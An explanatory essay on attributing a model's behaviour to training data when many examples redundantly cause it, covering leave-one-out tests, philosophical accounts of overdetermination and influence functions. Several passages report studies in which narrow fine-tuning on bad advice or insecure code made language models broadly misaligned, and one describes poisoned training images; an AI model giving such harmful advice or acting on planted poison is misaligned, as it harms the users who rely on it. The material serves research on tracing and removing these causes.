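# Attributing a model's behaviour to its training data when many examples redundantly cause it

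## What attribution asks, and why redundancy is a problem for it

Training data attribution connects a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, trace where a model picked up a fact, price data and, more recently, look for the origin of harmful behaviour. Most methods give each training example a number that represents its effect on some output. Attribution becomes difficult when many examples encourage the same behaviour. If any one of them is removed, the rest still produce the behaviour, so a test that removes examples one at a time detects no cause, even though the data as a whole produced it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and fewer than all of them would have been enough for the effect.

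### From training data to a number

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers fit these parameters to a training set, a collection of examples such as web pages, labelled photographs, or questions with sample answers. The loss measures how badly the current model predicts an example. For text, it is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a few examples and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. An example affects the model only through these shifts, and all the examples shift the same parameters.

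Large language models are trained in stages. They are first pretrained on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training from the resulting parameters on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Retraining means running the training process again, usually on an altered training set, to see what model results.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, break any attribution into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which parts of the training data to credit, and how to measure influence. The behaviour has to be expressed as a number. The loss will do for a single output, but a broad tendency takes more work to measure. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. They fine-tuned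 Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions, collecting ten answers to each, and had a second language model grade every answer from 0 to 9, counting those below 3 as misaligned. The number to attribute is the share of misaligned answers, which was around 45 per cent.

### The leave-one-out question

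Write v(S) for the behaviour of a model after training on a set of examples S, and D for the full training set. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is

v(D) − v(D without z),

the amount of the behaviour that disappears when someone retrains the model without z. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. Replace z with a whole set of examples and the same subtraction gives a group effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this change under removal as the natural ground truth for attribution, and the practical methods as relaxations of it.

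The standard is reasonable because it describes an experiment that someone could carry out, it works for any kind of model, and a layperson can follow it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls it a principled way to formalise tracing predictions to data. Influence functions, the best-known family of fast methods, approximate the result of the experiment without retraining.

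The direct experiment takes a lot of compute, though. Measuring every leave-one-out effect requires one training run per example plus one on the full data, and a single run per example is rarely enough because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary randomly between runs. *LoRIF* (2026) checks attribution scores against true leave-one-out effects for just 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trains one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The need to reduce this computation has driven much of the research in this field. Redundancy is a separate problem that would remain even if retraining took no compute.

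### Ten examples, any five of which suffice

Suppose a training set contains n interchangeable examples of some harmful lesson, and any k of them are enough to cause the behaviour. For any subset S of the training set, let v(S) be 1 if S contains at least k of the n examples, and 0 otherwise. Call this the threshold case, and set n = 10 and k = 5.

Removing any one of the ten examples leaves nine, which is more than five, so the behaviour stays at 1 and the leave-one-out effect is zero. Removing all ten ends the behaviour, so their group effect is 1. An investigator who removes one example at a time, putting each back before removing the next, will conclude that none of them caused the behaviour. The behaviour stops only when at least six are removed together.

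Real examples differ, and real behaviours rarely appear at a precise number of examples, but experiments come close to this pattern. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20 per cent of the bad career advice, the misalignment rate hardly changed. When they trained on only a random 5 per cent, about 295 examples, the rate was roughly the same as with the full set, but 1 per cent was too little. Still, the examples were not interchangeable. Removing the 20 per cent with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent.

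The pattern also appears outside language models. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted poisoned images in a training set so that the model would mislabel a particular test image. They could discard up to half the training data at random without changing the score the model gave to the wrong label. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, offer an explanation using a small curve-fitting problem. Deleting a training point right beside the test point does not move the fitted curve, because two neighbouring points hold it in place. In their terms, deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the data.

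Overdetermination is easy to confuse with joint causation. A motion's passing is overdetermined when it needs five votes from a committee of ten and all ten members vote for it. In joint causation every contribution is necessary, as when a safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. If a behaviour appears when at least k of n training examples are present, joint causation is the case where n = k, and the leave-one-out test detects every cause. With n = k = 10, removing any one example removes the behaviour, so each has an effect of 1 and the ten effects add up to 10, although the total effect is only 1. With n = 10 and k = 5, removing one example changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples generally have a larger effect as a group than the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect if the examples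 are redundant.

In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. A woman sees a burning shed and phones the fire brigade, and her neighbour, who was about to call, sees her on the phone and puts his own away. Her call brought the brigade, but removing it would make no difference to the outcome because he would have called instead. In the committee, by contrast, all ten votes were cast and counted alike. Something like preemption could happen in training if the model learns a lesson so well from early examples that later ones have a loss near zero and change the parameters very little. A leave-one-out effect of zero does not show whether this happened or all the examples contributed.

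### Redundancy in real corpora

Web text is full of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, states that 67 per cent of the 38.7 billion web documents left after basic filtering were exact duplicates. Near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, made up 23 per cent of the remainder. They come from repeated crawls of the same site and from text that several sites carry. The developers removed both kinds of copy, and later deliberately sampled the best text up to seven times.

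Exact copies can be enough to make the leave-one-out test useless. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that labels a new point by a vote among the five closest training points. Only three training points had a nonzero leave-one-out effect, and after the researchers added one copy of every point, none did. The remedy is to treat the copies of a document as one example and remove them together, which also works for near-copies if software can recognise them. Near-copies cause a further problem for methods that score examples individually and add up the scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* describes this problem as over-counting, where a list of the most influential examples may contain much the same text many times.

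Different texts that teach the same thing are much harder to group. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data for what they call semantic duplicates of test questions. These are training items so close in content to a test question that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Two short programs that flatten a nested list qualify even if one calls itself repeatedly and the other keeps a stack of pending items. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a CodeForces set of competition programming. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs.

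Training on one such text can also have much the same effect as training on another. Fine-tuning on exact copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and so did fine-tuning on semantic duplicates. Texts that were merely similar barely changed it. Semantic duplicates were less effective substitutes on MBPP, a programming benchmark. On the problems whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data, exact copies added 17 points and semantic duplicates added 2.

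In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied this sort of redundancy directly. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, with between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact, and measured what share of the true source documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact grew, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a relative of influence functions, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, another influence method. Part of this drop can be fixed with better technique. Changing the loss used to compute the gradients and scoring only the most relevant words of each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and settings. But even a method that found all 50 source documents would not show how many of them the model needed.

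Finally, very different training data can produce the same behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment with four separate data sets: insecure computer code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one model, the internal direction of change associated with misalignment was similar after medical and financial training (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction) but unrelated after medical and insecure-code training (−0.04). Each fine-tuned model was trained on only one of the data sets, so the experiment does not show what happens when one corpus contains all four. The results do make it likely that a corpus could contain several sets of examples that could each cause a behaviour alone but share no wording, topic or internal signature. An investigator could then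 remove all the medical advice and still have a misaligned model.

### The data attribution hypothesis

Most of this work rests on a belief that Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, named the "data attribution hypothesis", which holds that specific examples in the training data account for specific behaviours of a model. It implicitly assumes that the responsible set is small compared with the whole corpus. Lin and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their method saves training runs only if very few examples have an appreciable effect, and they defend this assumption for corrupted data and for unusual queries to which few examples are relevant. The more recent *STRIDE* (2026) relies on influence being sparse and additive, and reports checks on several data sets in which a small fraction of the examples accounted for most of the influence.

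The hypothesis that a small set of examples is responsible is very plausible for a fact that appears in two documents out of a billion. Under redundancy it becomes ambiguous, because "responsible" could mean enough to produce the behaviour or needed to keep it. Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar distinction between a sufficient set of points, which can stand in for the full data, and the most necessary points, which are what most influence methods look for. In a larger version of the threshold case, with 1,000 interchangeable examples, any 10 are enough to produce the behaviour, but ending it means removing 991. A small set is therefore responsible only in the first sense. Because the examples are interchangeable, a method that returns a short list has chosen arbitrarily from an astronomical number of possible groups of 10.

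Kirchenbauer and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that the set be small. They measure how densely the training data cluster around a test question. When they added paraphrases of test questions to the data, both the density and the model's accuracy rose. An investigator can use this measure to see how much support a behaviour has in the corpus, but not to identify the examples responsible.

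### What a meaningful score would have to do

Whether a score of zero is a mistake in the threshold case depends on what the score is for. One purpose is to predict how the result of training would change if some examples were missing, which *Distributional Training Data Attribution (2025)* describes as the classical goal of the field. For that purpose, zero is the correct score for each of the ten examples when only one is removed, but adding up the zeros to predict the effect of removing all ten gives a badly wrong answer.

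A score might instead have to identify causes. An auditor may want to know where a behaviour came from even if nobody intends to retrain the model, and one of the field's basic questions, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, is which training instances caused a prediction. A score of zero for each of the ten examples is a poor answer to that question, because the behaviour had a cause and, by construction, the ten examples are the only candidates. Whether each example is a cause, or only some larger group of them is, depends on the theory of causation.

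The last purpose is to divide responsibility. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, imagine 1,000 patients whose medical records train a model and ask how to compensate each of them. They judge leave-one-out inequitable and propose the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could be added. In the threshold case, the Shapley value divides a total of 1 equally among the ten examples, so each gets one tenth. This is a reasonable way to split a payment or a penalty, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one example, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

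## Whether each of several sufficient causes is a cause

Splitting a total of 1 into ten shares treats each of the ten examples as a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right when fewer than ten would have been enough. They usually discuss smaller cases, such as two people throwing rocks that hit a window at the same moment, when either rock alone would have shattered it. It isn't obvious whether each throw caused the shattering or only the two throws together did.

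### Dependence and chains of dependence

The leave-one-out test closely resembles a well-known theory of causation from Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. One event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. To decide what would have happened, Lewis imagines a situation where the other event is absent but everything else is as much like the real situation as possible, with the same past until just before that event. Similarly, an experimenter retrains a model without one example and keeps the other examples and the training code unchanged.

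Lewis holds that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why with two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have shot instead. Lewis therefore counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. The first assassin's bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim, and the death depends on that bullet because the second assassin has given up by the time it is in the air. These two steps connect her aim to the death, and no such chain starts from the second assassin's aim.

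The chain exists only because the backup drops out early. In training, the backup often comes later, as when a later example changes little because the model has already learned the same lesson from an early one. Between the two examples, the model has the lesson because of the early one, but the final behaviour does not depend on the model having it then, since the model would have learned it from the later example. After the later example, the behaviour does depend on the model having the lesson, but the model would have it even without the early example. So no chain links the early example to the behaviour through either point, although the model learned the lesson entirely from that example.

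Chains do not help with the two rocks either, because the window would still have shattered if only one of them had flown. Lewis distinguished such symmetric cases, where neither process cuts off the other, from preemption. He set them aside as poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. An auditor whose corpus contains the same lesson ten times still has to decide whether each example is a cause.

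### The case for calling each one a cause

In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) argues that each of the two rock throws is a cause of the shattering. He calls this view individualism, and he uses "collectivism" for the rival view that only the two throws together are a cause.

His first argument is that each throw has all the features we expect of a cause. Someone who knows that a rock is on its way can predict that the window will break. The throw explains the breakage, and a harder throw would have broken the window more forcefully. A vandal would not persuade a judge that he was blameless because the other rock would have broken the window anyway.

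The second argument is that an unbroken process runs from each throw to the window. Many philosophers already use such processes to distinguish a preempting cause from its backup, as when the first assassin's bullet reaches the dictator and the second's never leaves the gun. Schaffer argues that if a completed process identifies the cause in those cases, it should do so in symmetric cases too. He adds that a cause must be essential to the process, meaning that particular process would not have taken place without it. This condition rules out a dog barking in the distance during a murder, even though a little of the sound reaches the scene.

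Third, a collectivist has to explain what each rock does. If each does nothing, the pair has a power that neither rock has, which would be very odd in the case of rocks. If each causes part of the shattering, it is hard to deny that each is a cause, especially as that part would have been enough to break the window.

The last argument is about wording. People tend to think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but of one when they hear about a firing squad. Schaffer can explain the second reaction, because mentioning a single rifleman seems beside the point once the squad is the topic. He doesn't see a similar way for a collectivist to explain the first. Training data prompt the same two reactions, since "5,900 pieces of bad career advice" and "the bad-advice data set" describe the same files.

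These arguments are strongest when each cause would have been enough alone. In the threshold case with n = 10 and k = 5, no single example is enough. In a note, Schaffer mentions a similar case, in which ten columns support a roof that any five could hold up, but he does not develop it. The argument from prediction is weaker here, because knowing that one of the ten examples is in the corpus isn't enough to predict the behaviour. It is also not mysterious that five examples can do something that one can't.

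The arguments apply better to groups of examples than to single examples. Ten examples can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and each pair of groups is like the two rocks. If each group of five is a cause, we still need a further argument to show that its members are causes.

The argument from processes applies to single examples, since each one that shifts the parameters has an unbroken path to the finished model. But this is also true of examples unrelated to the behaviour, such as recipes and football reports. The requirement that a cause be essential to the process would have to exclude them, and it is hard to say what "the process" is when millions of examples adjust the same parameters.

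### The whole group, or no definite answer

The collectivist reply is that the shattering depended on the pair of rocks, not on either one. The window would still have shattered if only one rock had been thrown, but not if neither had. Schaffer discusses another version from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who held that causes raise the chance of their effects. With one rock on its way, the chance of a shattering is already 1, so the other rock can't raise it. Schaffer answers with a case of preemption, in which a vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a much stronger vandal from throwing. The weaker vandal's throw lowers the chance that the window will break, but if her rock breaks it, she certainly caused the breakage.

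A third collectivist argument, from Louis Loeb, relies on our judgements about individual causes being unclear. If two assassins shoot a man at once, it is unclear whether either of them killed him. Schaffer replies that an unclear verdict fits both views equally well. He also cites the legal scholar Tony Honoré, who pointed out that collectivism doesn't solve a court's problem, because the court must establish each person's responsibility separately unless the two acted together. An auditor has the same problem if the ten examples come from ten unrelated websites.

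Swanson argues in *Indeterminacy in Causation* that individualism makes overdetermination too similar to joint causation, which seems to me the best objection to it. If two rocks break a window that either would have broken alone, an individualist counts each rock as a cause. The individualist also counts each as a cause when the window is stronger and breaks only if both rocks hit it. But catching one rock would save only the stronger window, and people often want to know about causes so they can prevent things.

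Swanson doesn't accept collectivism either. On his view, it is indeterminate whether the first rock caused the shattering and indeterminate whether the second did, but the throwing of one or the other definitely did. He introduces the idea with two star players, Al of the Angels and Betty of the Brewers, in a year when a third team won the championship. If they had been team-mates, their team would have won, but it is indeterminate which of the two teams that would have been. So it is also indeterminate whether their playing apart caused the Angels' loss, and likewise for the Brewers' loss. But their playing apart did cause the fact that both teams lost. Swanson also warns against calling overdetermining causes "partial" causes, since that again confuses them with joint causes.

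The story of Al and Betty is an imperfect comparison for the threshold case, because its facts leave open what would have happened. In the threshold case, v(S) gives the behaviour for every possible subset of the data, so any indeterminacy must come from the word "cause", which could stand for several exact relations. Swanson allows for this kind of indeterminacy. If this diagnosis is right, an auditor can avoid the problem by stating which relation the audit tested.

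### How finely to describe the effect

Some philosophers have denied that overdetermination ever happens. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that two rocks shatter a window a little differently from one, so both are necessary for the exact shattering that occurred. Apparent overdetermination would then always be joint causation of an effect that has been described too vaguely.

Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination*, distinguishes overdetermination from joint causation by how sensitive the effect is to extra causes. In her example, two rocks hit a window together and break it, setting off an alarm that makes the same sound as it would have for one rock. The two throws overdetermine the sound. If the alarm instead gets louder with the force of the impact, the same two throws jointly cause the loud sound. Bernstein accepts that sensitivity is a matter of degree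 and that an effect may be insensitive only within a range. One of her alarms sounds the same for four, five or six rocks, but is quieter for three and louder for seven.

In attribution, the investigator chooses how finely to measure the model's behaviour. Almost every training example slightly changes the exact probabilities that a model gives to the next word, so by that measure most of the corpus jointly causes every output. Schaffer objects that such fine descriptions count too many things as causes, such as a dog whose barking slightly changes how a murder happens. If the measure is whether the model gives harmful advice at all, the same data may overdetermine the behaviour. The misalignment rate that Paulo and colleagues measured falls between these two, since removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed it but removing the most influential fifth lowered it.

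The causes also have to be distinct. Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined* separates several senses of "distinct". Someone could take away one thrower's rock and leave the other's, but nobody could take away all of a rock's particles and leave the rock. A web page and the one paragraph in it that teaches the behaviour are related like the rock and its particles, so a method that lists both has listed one cause twice.

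### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Groups of five were easier to defend as causes than single examples. In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a way to count the members of a group as causes too. In his best-known example, a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit is not enough on its own, because the fire also needs flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. Together these conditions are enough, but the others would not be enough without the short circuit. The combination is not necessary, since houses burn down in other ways. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

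Each of the two rocks is also an INUS condition. But according to Schaffer, Mackie held that the cause of a particular event must also be part of every minimal sufficient condition that is present. The second rock and a fragile window form a minimal sufficient condition that doesn't include the first rock, and the same is true with the rocks swapped. Neither rock therefore counts as a cause by itself, which made Mackie a collectivist.

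The legal test known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", leaves out this extra requirement. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Under the test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

The standard illustration is two separately started fires that merge and destroy a house. Either would have destroyed it alone. Under the usual legal test, an act caused the damage only if the damage would not have happened without it, so neither person who started a fire caused the loss. Under NESS, both fires are causes. The first fire, the wind and the dry ground between it and the house are together sufficient to destroy the house even without the second fire. The wind and dry ground are not sufficient by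 themselves, so the first fire is a cause even though the second would also have destroyed the house. The same reasoning applies to the second fire.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, finds the test simple and intuitive but objects that it lacks a clear definition of "sufficient". The definition matters in a case he takes from Wright, in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking a lethal dose seems sufficient for death, which would make Paula's act a cause. Calling the dose insufficient because the poison had not yet taken effect would make the test depend on already knowing which process killed Victoria.

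Retraining gives "sufficient" a usable meaning for training data. A set of examples is sufficient if a model trained on it, without the other candidates, shows the behaviour. The experimenter still has to fix the starting parameters and the rest of the corpus. A later example may have changed nothing in the real run because the model had already learned the behaviour. That example may still count as sufficient, because the test is a new run that leaves out the earlier ones.

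### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid the undefined word by writing down equations first. In their main example, a forest burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Let L be 1 if lightning struck and 0 otherwise, and define M the same way for the arsonist dropping the match and F for the fire. If either source is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). The equations work in only one direction, so setting L and M determines F, but a fire that started some other way would not change L or M.

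Suppose either source is enough and both occurred, so all three variables are 1. The 2005 version of the definition tests whether the match was a cause as follows.

1. The match and the fire must both have happened, as they did.
2. The investigator may change circumstances that lie outside the path from the match to the fire. Here that means setting L to 0, as if there had been no lightning. With L at 0, changing M from 1 to 0 changes F from 1 to 0, so the fire now depends on the match.
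3. With the match restored, the fire must still occur whether the investigator keeps the change to the lightning or undoes it. Since M = 1 is enough for F = 1 either way, the match passes.
4. The candidate must contain nothing superfluous. The match is a single event, so it passes again.

The same steps work for the lightning, so each is a cause.

The third step is stricter than in the original 2001 version because of a case involving two guns. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Loading the unused gun was plainly not a cause of the death. But if B had fired and C had not, the death would have depended on the loading, which was enough to make the loading a cause in the 2001 version. The 2005 version also requires the death to occur when the investigator undoes only some of these changes. If only B's shot is undone, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so the loading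 fails the test. The lightning and the match are each a cause in both versions.

Halpern published a modified definition in 2015 that restricts the second step. The investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they really had. Lightning did strike, so L stays at 1 when the match is tested alone, and the forest still burns without the match. The match is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is the lightning. Removing both prevents the fire and removing only one doesn't, so the pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of it. In the wet forest, where F = min(L, M), removing either one prevents the fire, so each is a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore keeps the distinction between overdetermination and joint causation that Swanson found missing from individualism.

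It also handles preemption if the causal model includes the right intermediate events. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. The causal model needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, which it didn't. If that variable is held at its actual value and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The equivalent in training would be to leave out an early example and replay the parameter updates that the later examples originally produced, instead of computing new ones. If the trained model then lacks the behaviour, the early example was a cause. Ordinary retraining hides this because it recomputes the later updates, which lets the later examples produce the behaviour instead.

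People can judge two cases differently even when the equations have the same form. Halpern describes an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who puts in an antidote anyway. The victim lives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as that of the forest fire. By the 2005 definition the antidote was a cause of survival, which most people would deny. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. Since people don't normally poison coffee, the investigator may not suppose that the assassin did.

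A similar case could easily arise in training if developers removed harmful documents from a corpus and also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, when either measure alone would have kept the model harmless. Whether the refusal training caused the harmlessness depends partly on whether an unfiltered corpus is the normal starting point. A method that uses only v(S) cannot take into account which starting point is normal.

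### Ten examples under each account

In the threshold case with n = 10 and k = 5, dependence finds no single cause, because removing one example leaves nine.

By the NESS test, all ten examples are causes, because adding any one of them to any four of the others makes a sufficient set, and the four alone are not sufficient. An example unrelated to the lesson never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it is not a cause.

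The 2001 and 2005 definitions agree. To test one example, suppose that five of the others were absent. The behaviour then depends on the tested example, since it and the remaining four make exactly five. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an election won by 11 votes to 0. It has the same structure, with n = 11 and k = 6, and every voter is a cause of the victory. He also gives each voter a degree of responsibility, which is a separate question from whether they are causes.

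Under the modified definition, a cause is a smallest set whose removal ends the behaviour. To leave fewer than k examples, an investigator must remove at least n − k + 1, which is six here. Any six of the ten examples therefore form a cause, which gives 210 causes. Each example belongs to 126 of them and so is part of a cause.

Collectivism usually gives the same answer as the modified definition when there are only two candidates, because the pair is then the whole group. The answers differ when there are ten candidates and removing any six would be enough to stop the behaviour. A collectivist still names all ten together as the cause. If the whole group is named because the behaviour depends on it, four of its members seem unnecessary.

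The table compares these verdicts with those for joint causation, where the behaviour needs all ten examples.

| Account | Any five of the ten are enough | All ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | No single example is a cause | Each example is a cause |
| Collectivism | The ten together are the cause | Each example is a cause |
| Indeterminacy | No definite answer for any one example | Each example is a cause |
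| NESS | Each example is a cause | Each example is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each example is a cause | Each example is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | Each set of six is a cause | Each example is a cause |

If an auditor reports only that an example "was a cause" in the NESS sense, the reader cannot tell whether deleting it would help. The modified definition does provide this information, but as a list of 210 overlapping sets, and the list grows very quickly with n.

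Whether an example counts as a cause also depends on which alternatives to it are considered. Swanson cites work by Jonathan Livengood showing that under several definitions based on equations, including the 2005 one, every abstention in a simple-majority election counts as a cause of the winner's victory, because each person who abstained could have voted the other way. The threshold case avoids this because an example can only be present or absent. If an investigator also considers rewriting examples, a harmless document counts as a cause of harmful behaviour merely because it could have been rewritten to discourage that behaviour.

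Yes-or-no verdicts can also change abruptly when examples differ in strength. Suppose the behaviour requires a total strength of 5, and the corpus contains the ten original examples, each with strength 1, and one weaker example with strength ½. The weak example never makes the difference, because four strong ones plus the weak one reach only 4½, and five strong ones are enough without it. It is therefore neither a cause by the NESS test nor part of a cause under the modified definition. If the corpus also contains a second weak example, four strong ones and both weak ones total exactly 5. Both weak examples are then causes by the NESS test and parts of causes under the modified definition, although the first is no stronger than before.

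## Influence functions and the error of adding up single scores

Training examples differ in how strongly they affect a model's behaviour, which a yes-or-no verdict on each one leaves out. Influence functions give every example a graded score without retraining the model. They estimate the effect of giving one example slightly less weight during training, then extrapolate linearly to the effect of removing it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The linear approximation works best for small changes to the data, but when many examples support the same behaviour, the change of interest is often large, such as removing all of them.

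### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε L(z, θ).

If ε is −1/N, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting z.

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The extra term changes the gradient by ε∇L(z, θ*), where ∇ means "the gradient of", so the parameters have to shift until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. A small shift Δθ changes the gradient by HΔθ. Setting HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ*) = 0 gives

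Δθ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

The last step converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the behaviour. If f(θ) is the number that measures the behaviour, a small shift changes it by about ∇f(θ*) · Δθ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With ε = −1/N, this estimates the change from deleting z. Reversing the sign gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

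influence score of z = −(1/N) ∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) is close to zero if the model already fits z well. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the parameter shift in directions where the average loss curves steeply, which many other examples also tend to constrain. The gradient ∇f(θ*) picks out the part of the shift that affects the behaviour. A positive score means that z promotes the behaviour, so if the behaviour is the loss on a test question, an example with a positive score makes the model worse at that question. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* calls such examples harmful.

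We can try the formula on a model with one parameter, a guess, which trains on ten numbers (five 1s and five 0s) with half the squared error as its loss. The best guess is the average, 0.5. If the behaviour is the guess itself, H and ∇f are both 1. The loss gradient for a 1 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so each 1 gets a score of 0.05. Retraining without one of the 1s lowers the guess to 4/9, so the true effect is about 0.056, slightly more than the estimate.

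### What changes in a large model

Large language models don't meet the assumptions of this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too big to store.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, deal with the first problem by replacing H with G + λI. G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, approximates H by treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. The damping term λI adds the same small amount of curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. With this substitution, the score approximates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model rather than of retraining from scratch. In this adjustment, one example's weight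 changes while a penalty keeps the outputs and parameters close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this adjustment but left open how well it captures the effects of training.

To make the inverse of the curvature matrix practical to compute, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Its simpler predecessor, K-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, which lets it replace one huge matrix with two much smaller ones. EK-FAC keeps the directions that these two matrices define but re-estimates the curvature along each direction from data. They used it to compute scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters, although only for one type of layer.

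EK-FAC remains a standard choice. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) found in a retraining test on GPT-2 that it performed best among the methods that can handle billions of parameters. For models of up to 32 billion parameters, where retraining would have taken too much compute, the paper judged other methods by their agreement with EK-FAC. *Under the Influence* (2026) filtered training data in controlled ways and found that influence functions generally identify the relevant examples, with K-FAC the most consistent version. Other work has made the inverse more accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), for example, uses EK-FAC to speed up a more exact calculation. But even a perfect inverse would give only what *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls a local reweighting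 analysis.

### Why the scores add up when the effects do not

To score a group, an investigator gives all its members the extra weight ε. The gradient then changes by the sum of the members' gradients. Each of these is multiplied by the same H⁻¹ and ∇f(θ*), so the group's score is always the sum of its members' scores. As Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, this additivity follows from the first-order approximation and is not true of retraining.

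In the model that guesses an average, the influence scores of the five 1s add up to 0.25, but removing all five lowers the guess from 0.5 to 0. Removing them one after another lowers it by 0.056, 0.069, 0.089, 0.119 and finally 0.167. Each deletion lowers the guess by more than the one before because fewer 1s are left to keep the average high. The influence score doesn't capture this increase because it uses the gradients and curvature of the full data set for every deletion.

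Exact copies can make the error much larger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, analysed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an input's features. The leverage h of a training example is the amount by which the model's prediction for that example moves when its label moves by 1. If there are c identical copies, removing all of them has

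c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For c = 5 and h = 0.19, this is 5 × 0.81 / 0.05 = 81. If the effects added up, it would be 5.

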